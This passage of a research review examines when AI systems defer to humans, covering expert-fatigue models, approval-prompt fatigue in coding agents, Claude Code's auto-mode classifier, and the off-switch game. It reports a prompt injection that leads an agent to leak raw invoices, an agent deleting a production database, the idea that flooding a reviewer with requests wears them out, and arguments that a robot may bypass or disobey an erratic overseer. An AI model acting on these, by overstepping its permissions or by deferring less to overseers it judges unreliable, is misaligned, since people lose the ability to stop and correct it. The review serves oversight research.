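| Normal fatigue | 76.9% | 73.1% | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 67.5% |

FALCON's lead was generally larger when the expert tired. When the expert's accuracy stayed high, dividing the work between human and machine did not improve performance, as the idea of a temporal crossing would predict.

It is less clear that FALCON leads because it models fatigue. At equal coverage, two systems defer the same number of cases, and a simulated expert of this kind gives both the same expected number of right answers, so the fatigue curve gives neither an advantage. If all the methods faced the same experts, FALCON's lead probably came mostly from being better at picking out the images that the classifier would get wrong. This does not explain why the lead grew with fatigue, though the unreliable answers of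 tired experts may have made the older methods harder to train. The fatigue curve should be more useful for choosing the coverage, which this comparison does not test.

Another test used the decline that Cowley and Gale measured in real mammogram readers, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the older methods, but Zhang and colleagues applied that decline to a simulated expert classifying colon tissue.

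### Learning the pattern from past sessions

Mou and colleagues assume no particular shape for the decline. Their system uses a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a memory from one case to the next. At each step, its inputs are the current case and whether the expert was right about the last deferred case with a known result. If the machine decides a case, nobody learns how the expert would have done, so the network keeps using the older result. Mou and colleagues also trained a simpler version that has a separate deferral rule for each position in the session and no record of the expert's answers.

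For realistic patterns, they used the picture labels in CIFAR-10H. Each of its 2,571 annotators labelled 200 pictures in a row, with ten attention checks mixed in. Eighteen annotators lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, including the nine described earlier, who passed these checks. Other people remained accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures do not explain the drops. With so many annotators, a few of the drops could be due to chance. Even counting those, under 1% of annotators had declines this large in this short, easy task.

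Three of the eighteen annotators served as models for simulated experts. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Annotator 1004 had a sudden lapse and recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The other two tasks were finding signs of disease in chest X-rays and classifying tweets as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. The X-ray figures are AUROC, the probability that the system ranks a random case with a given sign above a random case without it. The other figures measure accuracy.

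| Task and simulated expert | Ordinary system | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Pictures, annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Pictures, annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general work | 79.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| X-rays, emergency department | 77.4% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
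| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

Both versions beat the ordinary system every time, but the recurrent network was hardly better than the simpler version, which is not given the expert's record. Most of the benefit came from learning when in a session this expert tends to fail, which works if later sessions resemble earlier ones.

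The largest gain on the pictures also came from the least realistic expert, Annotator 454, who passed only six of the ten attention checks. An ordinary quality filter would have removed this annotator before any deferral system was used.

The X-ray results depend on deliberately exaggerated changes in the expert's accuracy. The weekly pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each draft matched the version reviewed by senior staff. The match worsened over the day and partly recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to the accuracy range of real radiologists, but found the changes too small to affect the decision to defer. They therefore amplified the changes until the simulated expert's accuracy varied between about 50% and 100%, which they describe as a stress test. With changes of realistic size, an ordinary system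 might have done just as well.

### Late, wrong or missing feedback

A hospital may learn weeks later, or never, whether a radiologist was right. Mou and colleagues therefore tested the recurrent network with delayed, incorrect and missing feedback. For annotator 454, immediate, correct feedback had added 0.36 percentage points. That gain fell to 0.15 when results arrived only every ten steps, 0.27 when 30% of them were wrong, and 0.25 when three-quarters were missing. Delay reduced the gain most, probably because the expert had changed by the time the results arrived. For the other two annotators, feedback never added as much as 0.05 points. The 0.36-point gain is itself uncertain, with a standard error of 0.21.

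In harder tests, the researchers extended the sessions from 50 steps to 60 and changed the expert's accuracy for the last ten. When annotator 54 became ten points less accurate than at step 50, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the ordinary system over those steps. The simpler version, which kept using its last rule, stayed ahead of the ordinary system in every such test, though by less than one point for annotators 54 and 1004. A system with a record of the expert's answers may still use it poorly in a session longer than any it trained on.

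### An assumed curve or a learned history

The two methods make nearly opposite assumptions about what tires an expert.

| | FALCON | Expert-drift method |
|---|---|---|
| What the system knows about the expert | Number of cases handled | Position in the session and latest known result |
| Shape of the decline | Assumed | Learned from past sessions |
| Effect of a request on later accuracy | Changes it | None |
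| Effect of a case that the machine handles | None | Same as a case that the expert handles |
| Recovery within a session | None | Possible, if past sessions included it |
| Effect of case difficulty on the expert's errors | None | None, except when real answers are replayed |

In FALCON's simulation, an expert who waits while the machine decides 150 cases is as fresh as at the start. This could be roughly true of someone who rests between requests, but not of an overseer who has to keep watching, since people get worse at detecting rare signals as they wait for them. In Mou and colleagues' simulation, the expert declines at the same rate whether the system defers every case or none. This better fits a doctor whose shift is full of other work. An overseer of an AI agent may well tire from both watching and handling requests, and neither method models that combination.

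In FALCON, experts also do not recover until the next session. If they could recover sooner, timing would matter, because the system could space out its requests or wait until after a break. The X-ray experts in the other method do recover after lunch, but on a fixed schedule that the system cannot influence.

At any given moment, each simulated expert is as likely to be right about a hard case, such as a blurred scan, as about an easy one. This makes it look unusually effective to give people the cases that confuse the machine, but real people often find the same cases difficult. Harder cases may also tire them more, which Zhang and colleagues list among FALCON's limitations.

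Mou and colleagues partly checked the effect of difficulty by replaying the three annotators' real answers. The recurrent network beat the ordinary system by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, close to the simulated gains, though the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. However, the system had learned each annotator's pattern from a smoothed version of the same 200 answers, so the replay does not test it on a new session.

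### How people respond when a machine defers

Both simulations also assume that people judge cases the machine has declined just as they judge any others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients with severe breathing trouble, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They had no help with the first three. For the other six, an AI system estimated how likely each condition was.

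On conditions that the AI got wrong, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong estimate. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians failed to treat conditions that needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI. The effect was strongest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. All of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

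The unaided cases always came first, so the order could explain some of the difference. But *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment with wildlife-conservation data, also found that people's accuracy depended on whether they knew that the system had deferred and what it had predicted. Accuracy figures from unaided work may therefore be too high, so a designer should measure the expert's accuracy on deferred cases with the actual message on the screen.

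### Several experts with limited capacity

With several experts, the standard rule sends each case to whoever is most likely to be right, so if one person is better than everyone else, that person gets every case. Alves and colleagues' method, DeCCaF, instead assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within a limit on each expert's workload.

Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one case. Analyst A would be right about the first case with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.90. For analyst B, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. Giving the first case to A, the better analyst, leaves the second to B, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the cases gives 1.80. DeCCaF compares assignments in this way across a whole batch of cases, using a model that predicts each analyst's errors from the details of the case. It can learn from ordinary records in which only one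 analyst saw each case, and it can give missed frauds more weight than false alarms.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank-account applications with teams of nine simulated analysts. Unlike the experts in the two fatigue simulations, these analysts were more likely to make errors on some applications than on others. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than an earlier learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random.

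The workload limit is a crude substitute for a fatigue curve. DeCCaF treats an analyst as equally accurate on every case up to the limit and then assigns them no more, so the designer has to know after how many cases accuracy starts to fall. Alves and colleagues also warn that the best analyst may get the hardest cases and therefore appear less accurate than the others. A system that estimated reliability from those answers could underrate that analyst. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would also reveal changes in a person's accuracy.

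*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns while it works, as experts come and go, and receives only the result of the option it chose. Like the learning algorithm for office robots, it occasionally picks an available option at random. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose experts are forecasters. It uses one expert's answer to also update its estimates for similar experts it did not ask.

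Dang and colleagues prove that their system's total shortfall, compared with the best fixed rule of its type, grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two-thirds. The upper limit on the average shortfall per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. The system may learn faster in practice, but the guarantee offers little assurance about an expert who tires within an afternoon.

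Content reviewers can become a bottleneck, just as a robot operator can. In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose sending a post for review only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine outweighs the delay to other posts. They estimate this delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the threshold for requesting a review rises as the queue grows. They assume that reviewers always judge correctly, so a long queue only delays decisions. If real reviewers hurry when the queue is long, each extra request also makes other reviews less accurate, and the threshold should rise faster.

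## How often to ask, and in what form

In Turan's model of the people who approve a coding agent's actions, the agent's requests tire the reviewers, so asking more often can make the system less safe.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan's simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests in a session, n, reaches the reviewer's capacity, C. After that, reliability is the larger of 0.2 and

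1 − 0.02(n − C).

With a capacity of 25, reliability is 0.6 at request 45 and reaches the floor of 0.2 at request 65.

Turan applied the model to 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of which needed approval or should never have run. A language model scored each action's risk, and the system sent the reviewer every action that scored above a threshold. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through at the best threshold and when the system sent the reviewer every action.

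| Capacity | Share of actions sent at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that got through, best threshold | Dangerous actions that got through, everything sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A system that sends its reviewer too few requests lets dangerous actions run without review, but too many requests lead to careless answers. The best number lies in between and is higher for a reviewer with more capacity. The same model implies that anyone who could greatly increase the number of requests could wear a reviewer out on purpose.

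Like FALCON's fatigue curve, this one is an assumption. Turan did not fit it to data from real reviewers and presents the result as a reason to study them. In the model, the reviewer recovers only between sessions, and a trivial request is as tiring as a hard one. The shares that got through are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, many of them ambiguous or disguised, which the language model scored poorly.

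Asking less often helps only if the system drops the right requests. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, including ten dangerous ones spread evenly through the session, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. In the next table, the first column of catches uses Turan's curve, and the second uses rates close to those of Anthropic's testers, 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that.

| Requests sent | Dangerous actions among them | Caught, Turan's curve | Caught, testers' rates |
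|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 50, chosen by a good filter | 9 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 50, chosen at random | 5 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

On Turan's curve, a good filter raises the number of catches by 40%. Halving the requests at random lowers the number because the reviewer, although fresher, never sees half of the dangers.

The choice hardly matters at the testers' rates. Their decline from 17% to 5% is a relative drop of about 70%, close to the drop Turan assumed, but Turan's model starts from a perfect fresh reviewer. Turan acknowledges that this is optimistic, so the model underestimates how many dangerous actions get through. Fewer requests alone cannot restore oversight if fresh reviewers miss five dangers in six.

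A low starting point may not be permanent, however. In Yan's experiment, people who judged plain descriptions of everyday actions blocked roughly 60% of the overreach. The timing and wording of a request, and who answers it, could therefore matter more than the number of requests.

### The cost of an interruption

The worked example near the start of this report used a fixed cost of 1 for each request. In practice, the cost depends on what the person is doing. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes a Microsoft email system, built around Outlook 2000, that estimated this cost before alerting anyone. It used the person's calendar, the sounds in their office and their typing and mouse movements to assign a probability to each state of attention, such as browsing or writing. The expected cost of an alert is the average of its costs in these states, weighted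 by their probabilities.

The benefit of an alert is the delay it saves. Most people check their messages eventually, so the system should count only the time between now and when they would have looked anyway. It should send the alert if

(loss per minute of delay) × (minutes until the person would look) > expected cost of interruption.

For example, suppose an agent needs an answer from a user who would not otherwise see the question for 30 minutes. If each minute of waiting carries a penalty of 0.2, an alert avoids a penalty of 6. Interrupting the user carries a penalty of 10 if they are concentrating and 1 if they are not. If there is a 70% chance that they are concentrating, the expected penalty for interrupting is 7.3, so the agent should wait. If the chance is 40%, the expected penalty is 4.6, so the agent should ask.

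The same rule can justify grouping requests. Three questions worth 6 each are worth 18 together, so a single alert covering all three is worthwhile even if the disruption it causes is rated 9 instead of 7.3. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values this way overestimates the benefit if the messages are about the same thing.

In a test on 200 emails, the software's urgency ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with those of one of the researchers. The researchers did not report whether the alerts helped people work better. Interruptions also bother some people more than others. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a study in which some phone users did not mind interruptions at work and others found them seriously disruptive, so a system would need to learn each person's preferences.

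A request needs a correct answer, but a busy user may click "approve" just to get back to work. A badly timed request can therefore lead to a worse decision as well as disturb the user. The rule for emails covers only the disturbance, since an email just has to reach its reader.

### Waiting, finding someone else or stopping

If the helper is tired or busy, the system can wait. In the earlier worked example, where 2% of actions were dangerous, asking an alert helper was worth 6.6 when the potential harm was 1,000, and stopping was worth 0. Waiting for the helper to recover is therefore better than stopping if the delay reduces that value by less than 6.6. When the potential harm was 100, asking an alert helper was worth 8.4 and acting alone was worth 7.8, so waiting is better than acting alone only if the delay reduces the value of asking by less than 0.6.

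Sending the request to someone else avoids the wait, but the new person may not know what the agent is supposed to do. This matters less for a robot that needs a lift button pressed than for a coding agent that is trying to change a database.

A second opinion is useful mainly when both reviewers are alert and the stakes are high. Suppose either reviewer can stop the action and their mistakes are independent. A second alert reviewer raises the value of asking from 6.6 to 7.2 at a harm of 1,000, but lowers it from 8.4 to 7.4 at a harm of 100, because the extra interruption and false alarms outweigh the extra catches. Two tired reviewers who each catch 15% of dangers would together catch about 28%, far below the 57% needed to make asking better than stopping. In this example, adding more tired reviewers never makes asking the better choice, because each one adds another interruption.

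Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the "pragmatic" one labeled 87 safe. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but a rule that lets either reviewer stop an action would give most of the control to the stricter one.

If no suitable person is available, the system can stop or look for a safer way to do the job. An agent about to delete a folder could move it to an archive instead, so a careless approval would do little damage.

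### Batches, checkpoints and plans

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then ask the user to review all its changes together, so that the user can judge related actions in context. This suits edits that the user can undo, but for a payment or a permanent deletion the review would come too late. A long batch can also hide one bad change among many good ones.

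*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often an agent should pause for review so that the user finishes a task correctly in the shortest expected time. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task correctly only about 35% of the time. If it makes a mistake in step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it must redo nine steps. A check after step 5 reduces this to four, but saves nothing if the first mistake comes in step 6 or later. The method compares the time spent on checks with the expected time spent finding mistakes and repeating work, and works backwards from the last step to choose the best places to pause.

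Forty-eight people tried this with simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with one check at the end, checks at the calculated points cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

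Those results concern time rather than safety. The calculation assumes that users recognise every mistake when they check, which Anthropic's testers failed to do. Zhou and colleagues themselves suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

Asking the user to approve a plan lets them object before anything has happened, and people seem to read plans more carefully than single prompts. But agents change course as they work, and Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. An agent with an approved plan should therefore ask again if it needs to do something outside that plan.

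Standing permissions reduce requests further but tend to broaden over time. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examine 21 agent systems and point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, while nothing narrows it again. They trace an agent's deletion of a production database on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 to permissions too broad for the task. Permissions that expire at the end of a task would limit this growth but require a few more requests.

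### Showing what an action will do

A request may get a bad answer because it leaves out the important facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so even a careful reviewer could approve the request.

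Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four designs. The first gave only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

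| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who saw the combined effect refused more requests of both kinds, but they also became better at telling the two kinds apart. When all answers for each design are pooled, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.77 with the combined effect. A better prompt can therefore help reviewers distinguish between requests, which a break probably cannot do, because the prompt gives them evidence they didn't have before.

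Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. The benefit of the last step, from showing the log to showing the combined effect, is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, this step reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each design.

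The better prompts took about twice as long to read as the plainest one and felt more demanding. At these speeds, 50 requests would take 28 minutes instead of 14. Participants in the study answered at most 12 scored requests, half of which were unsafe. A developer who sees one dangerous request in a hundred might stop reading the longer prompts too. The longer prompts are therefore most promising for systems that have already cut the number of requests.

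### Friction, breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend making approval harder at important moments, although designers usually try to make it easy. The agent could ask users to record their own decision before they see its recommendation, or to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" It could also offer several options instead of a single "approve" button. These measures are meant to interrupt habitual approval, so they would probably lose their effect if they appeared on every request.

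Friction also has to improve answers enough to justify its added cost. In the worked example with a potential harm of 1,000, suppose an extra question raises the cost of a request from 1 to 3. The question would then have to raise a tired helper's hit rate from 15% to about 67% for asking to be better than stopping. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals on research into automation and decision-making and have not tested them on people who supervise agents. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

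Enforced breaks do not rely on tired people noticing that they are tired. On Turan's curve, if a break after 50 requests fully restored the reviewer, they would catch 8.7 of the ten dangers in the 100-action example instead of 5.6, without any filter. At the testers' rates, they would catch 1.7 instead of 1.1. A break can at best return people to the state they started in, so it will not change an existing habit of approving requests.

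Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs across shifts. In one form of rotation, people alternate between working with the agent and doing the same kind of work without it. Unlike ordinary rest, this could preserve the skills they need to judge the agent's work. A hospital or a security team can organise such shifts, but a developer working alone has nobody to hand over to.

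### Automatic review in place of prompts

Anthropic has instead stopped asking users about most actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, which the company calls a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November, though a few configurations, including runs without a user present, still started in manual mode.

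Only some actions reach the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because it cannot do much harm by reading and the user can review edits through version control. The classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Its default rules block four broad kinds of action:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
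- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- running untrusted code or searching for passwords to use
- bypassing review or changing systems that other people share

If a user says "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete several branches from a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Anthropic describes a classifier that works in two stages. A fast first check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reasons about the action before making a final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to approve an action. It also does not receive the results of the agent's commands, which could contain hostile instructions.

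After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. The session returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If no user is present, the run ends.

In the tester experiment, auto mode's block rate of 89% did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using both would have raised the block rate only to 89.6%.

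The classifier does less well on subtler cases. In an earlier test of 52 real actions in which agents had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If 1% of actions were dangerous and these rates held, about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct, a far better record than prompting before every command.

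Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among those that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a model graded the harm.

According to Anthropic's documentation, users can write rules that always block an action or always require a prompt, and these rules apply before the classifier runs. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

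### Whether automatic review repairs oversight

Auto mode does not make users better reviewers, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that automation of this kind erodes the skills and awareness people need when it fails. If the classifier blocks the agent three times, a user who has seen no prompts for two hours may suddenly have to approve actions with little idea of what the agent has been doing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern that when AI developers use AI to oversee AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

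A classifier does replace human judgement, but reviewers had been applying very little judgement to the prompts it replaces. It is a large improvement over reviewers like Anthropic's testers, though Anthropic says it may be worse than someone who reads every request carefully.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objects for a different reason. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so he prefers a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to files and networks by fixed rules. A sandbox doesn't depend on an alert human or a reliable classifier. But it cannot judge the actions it allows, and Anthropic points out that users have to reconfigure it whenever the agent needs a new kind of access.

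Wang and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a model cannot recover wishes the user never expressed. They also observed that none of their 21 systems relied on a model to infer what users wanted, and took this as evidence that human approval works better. The spread of auto mode has weakened that second point, but an outside test supports the first. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on tasks with deliberately vague limits. In one, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of projects but did not say that it should delete only the user's own. The automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones.

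Stronger models did not reliably solve the problem, because the necessary information was missing. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of the agent's commands. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of these actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted ones. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no actions outside them.

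Asking about limits once at the start may therefore help more than dozens of later prompts. However, the experiment used complete and correct limits taken from the benchmark's answers, and real users may forget some.

People can also handle the cases that an automatic check cannot decide. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and suggest sending the unknown cases to a reviewer with a note of the missing evidence. In their test, the monitor returned "unknown" for 6 of 120 forbidden actions and 2 of 120 permitted ones. If 1% of an agent's actions were forbidden, a reviewer would receive fewer than two requests per hundred actions, and about 97% of those requests would be for permitted actions.

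## When doubt about the human becomes a reason to defer less

A lost robot that stops asking an unreliable neighbour for directions gives up only some information. But an overseer's job is to stop the machine when something is wrong, so a machine that relies less on an overseer it rates as tired or careless is also deciding when its own oversight applies. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a machine should do this, and have mostly argued about it using a small mathematical model called the off-switch game.

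### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that is considering an action and a person who can switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. The action has a value to the person, U, which can be positive or negative. The person knows U, while the robot only has probabilities for its possible values. The robot has three choices:

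- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off

If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, waiting is worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the expected value. Without waiting, the robot can get the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

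Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational person allows every good action and stops every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot cannot lose by waiting, even if it is almost sure that the action is good, because the person will stop it only if the action is bad. In the earlier example, with a 2% chance of a harm of 1,000 and otherwise a benefit of 10, acting alone is worth −10.2 and stopping is worth 0. Waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 0.98 × 10, or 9.8, if the request itself has no downside.

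The theorem requires the person's decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, or a person pressed the switch without considering the action, waiting could never beat the better of the other two choices.

### An erratic human

To model a person who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic the person is. If β is close to zero, the person is almost always right. As β grows, the decision approaches a coin toss. Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10 and β is 10, so the person decides correctly 73% of the time.

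| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act alone | Switch off | Wait for a rational person | Wait for the erratic person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 10% | −8 | 0 | 1 | −1.7 |

The robot should wait for the rational person in every row. With the erratic person, it should act alone if it is 90% sure of doing good, wait if it is 60% sure, and switch itself off if it is 90% sure of doing harm. In this example, once the robot is more than 73% sure either way, its own guess is more likely to be right than the person's decision. A robot that was certain would never wait for someone who might make a mistake.

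If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive to defer therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value. The subtracted term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

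Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has quite good information about what it should do, while the toddler could not recognise a fault or respond sensibly to one. It would therefore be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. They add that this argument concerns the child's reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

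The formula for mistakes underestimates how often inattentive people err. It makes errors rarest when the stakes are highest, and it always gives a harmful action less than a 50% chance of approval. No value of β can therefore describe the tired helper in the worked example, who approves 85% of dangerous actions, or Anthropic's testers, who approved 86%. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed this restriction by allowing any belief and any pattern of errors. They found that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. (Their printed theorem has one wrong term, but the proof has the right one.) Their result matches this report's formula for the value of asking, except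 that it leaves out the burden of the request.

Uncertainty can lead a robot to defer only if its software tracks that uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices and then decided whether to defer. Versions that estimated their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but a version that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did. They also show that if communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

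Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers cannot solve this problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra doubt makes the robot defer more but get less done, and the loss is greater when it has many actions to choose from.

### Why an obedient robot can do worse

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken. An obedient robot carries out every order, including the mistaken ones. Another kind of robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the person's preferences from all the orders so far, then does whatever best suits those preferences, even if that goes against the latest order.

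Suppose someone always prefers the same one of two routes but sometimes orders the wrong one, and the mistakes are independent. A simple robot that infers the person's preference could take whichever route they have ordered more often.

| Share of orders that are right | Obedient robot is right | Inferring robot is right after 9 orders | Inferring robot is right after 101 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
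| 70% | 70% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 98% |

The inferring robot eventually gains about 30 percentage points over an obedient one with the more accurate person and 38 with the less accurate person. The second gain is larger because an obedient robot would have copied more mistakes from that person. But less accurate orders are weaker evidence of what the person wants, so the gain takes longer. After nine orders, it is still larger with the more accurate person. Milli and colleagues found both effects in simulations with ten possible actions. They also proved that, given a correct model of the person, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational.

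This advantage depends on mistakes that cancel out over time. A user who clicks "approve" out of habit makes the same mistake repeatedly.

### Wrong models of the person

A robot can also be wrong about what people care about. If it compares routes only by time and tolls, and its owner chooses a slower road to avoid a school, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and take the faster road. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots that left out some of the features that mattered obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore err towards including more features.

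Misjudging how erratic the person is does less damage, at least when the robot uses maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the preferences that would make the person's actual orders most probable. Under the formula for noisy decisions, a wrong value of β scales all the estimated preferences by the same factor. Their ranking stays the same, so the robot chooses the same actions. But the theoretically best robot combines the orders with prior beliefs about what people want, so a wrong β makes it give the orders too much or too little weight.

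This is useful for a machine that can't measure its helper precisely, but the proof assumes that β never changes. It doesn't cover someone who becomes more erratic during a shift, or someone who approves requests out of habit and whose errors don't follow the formula.

Maximum likelihood also gives the robot a way to check its own model. A robot that uses it should follow almost any first order, because some set of preferences would usually justify that order. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey ten orders and check whether it would have obeyed each one as a first order. If it would often have refused, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. This improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the others' results after the trial period. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders,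 but should err towards obedience for now.

### What each mistake costs

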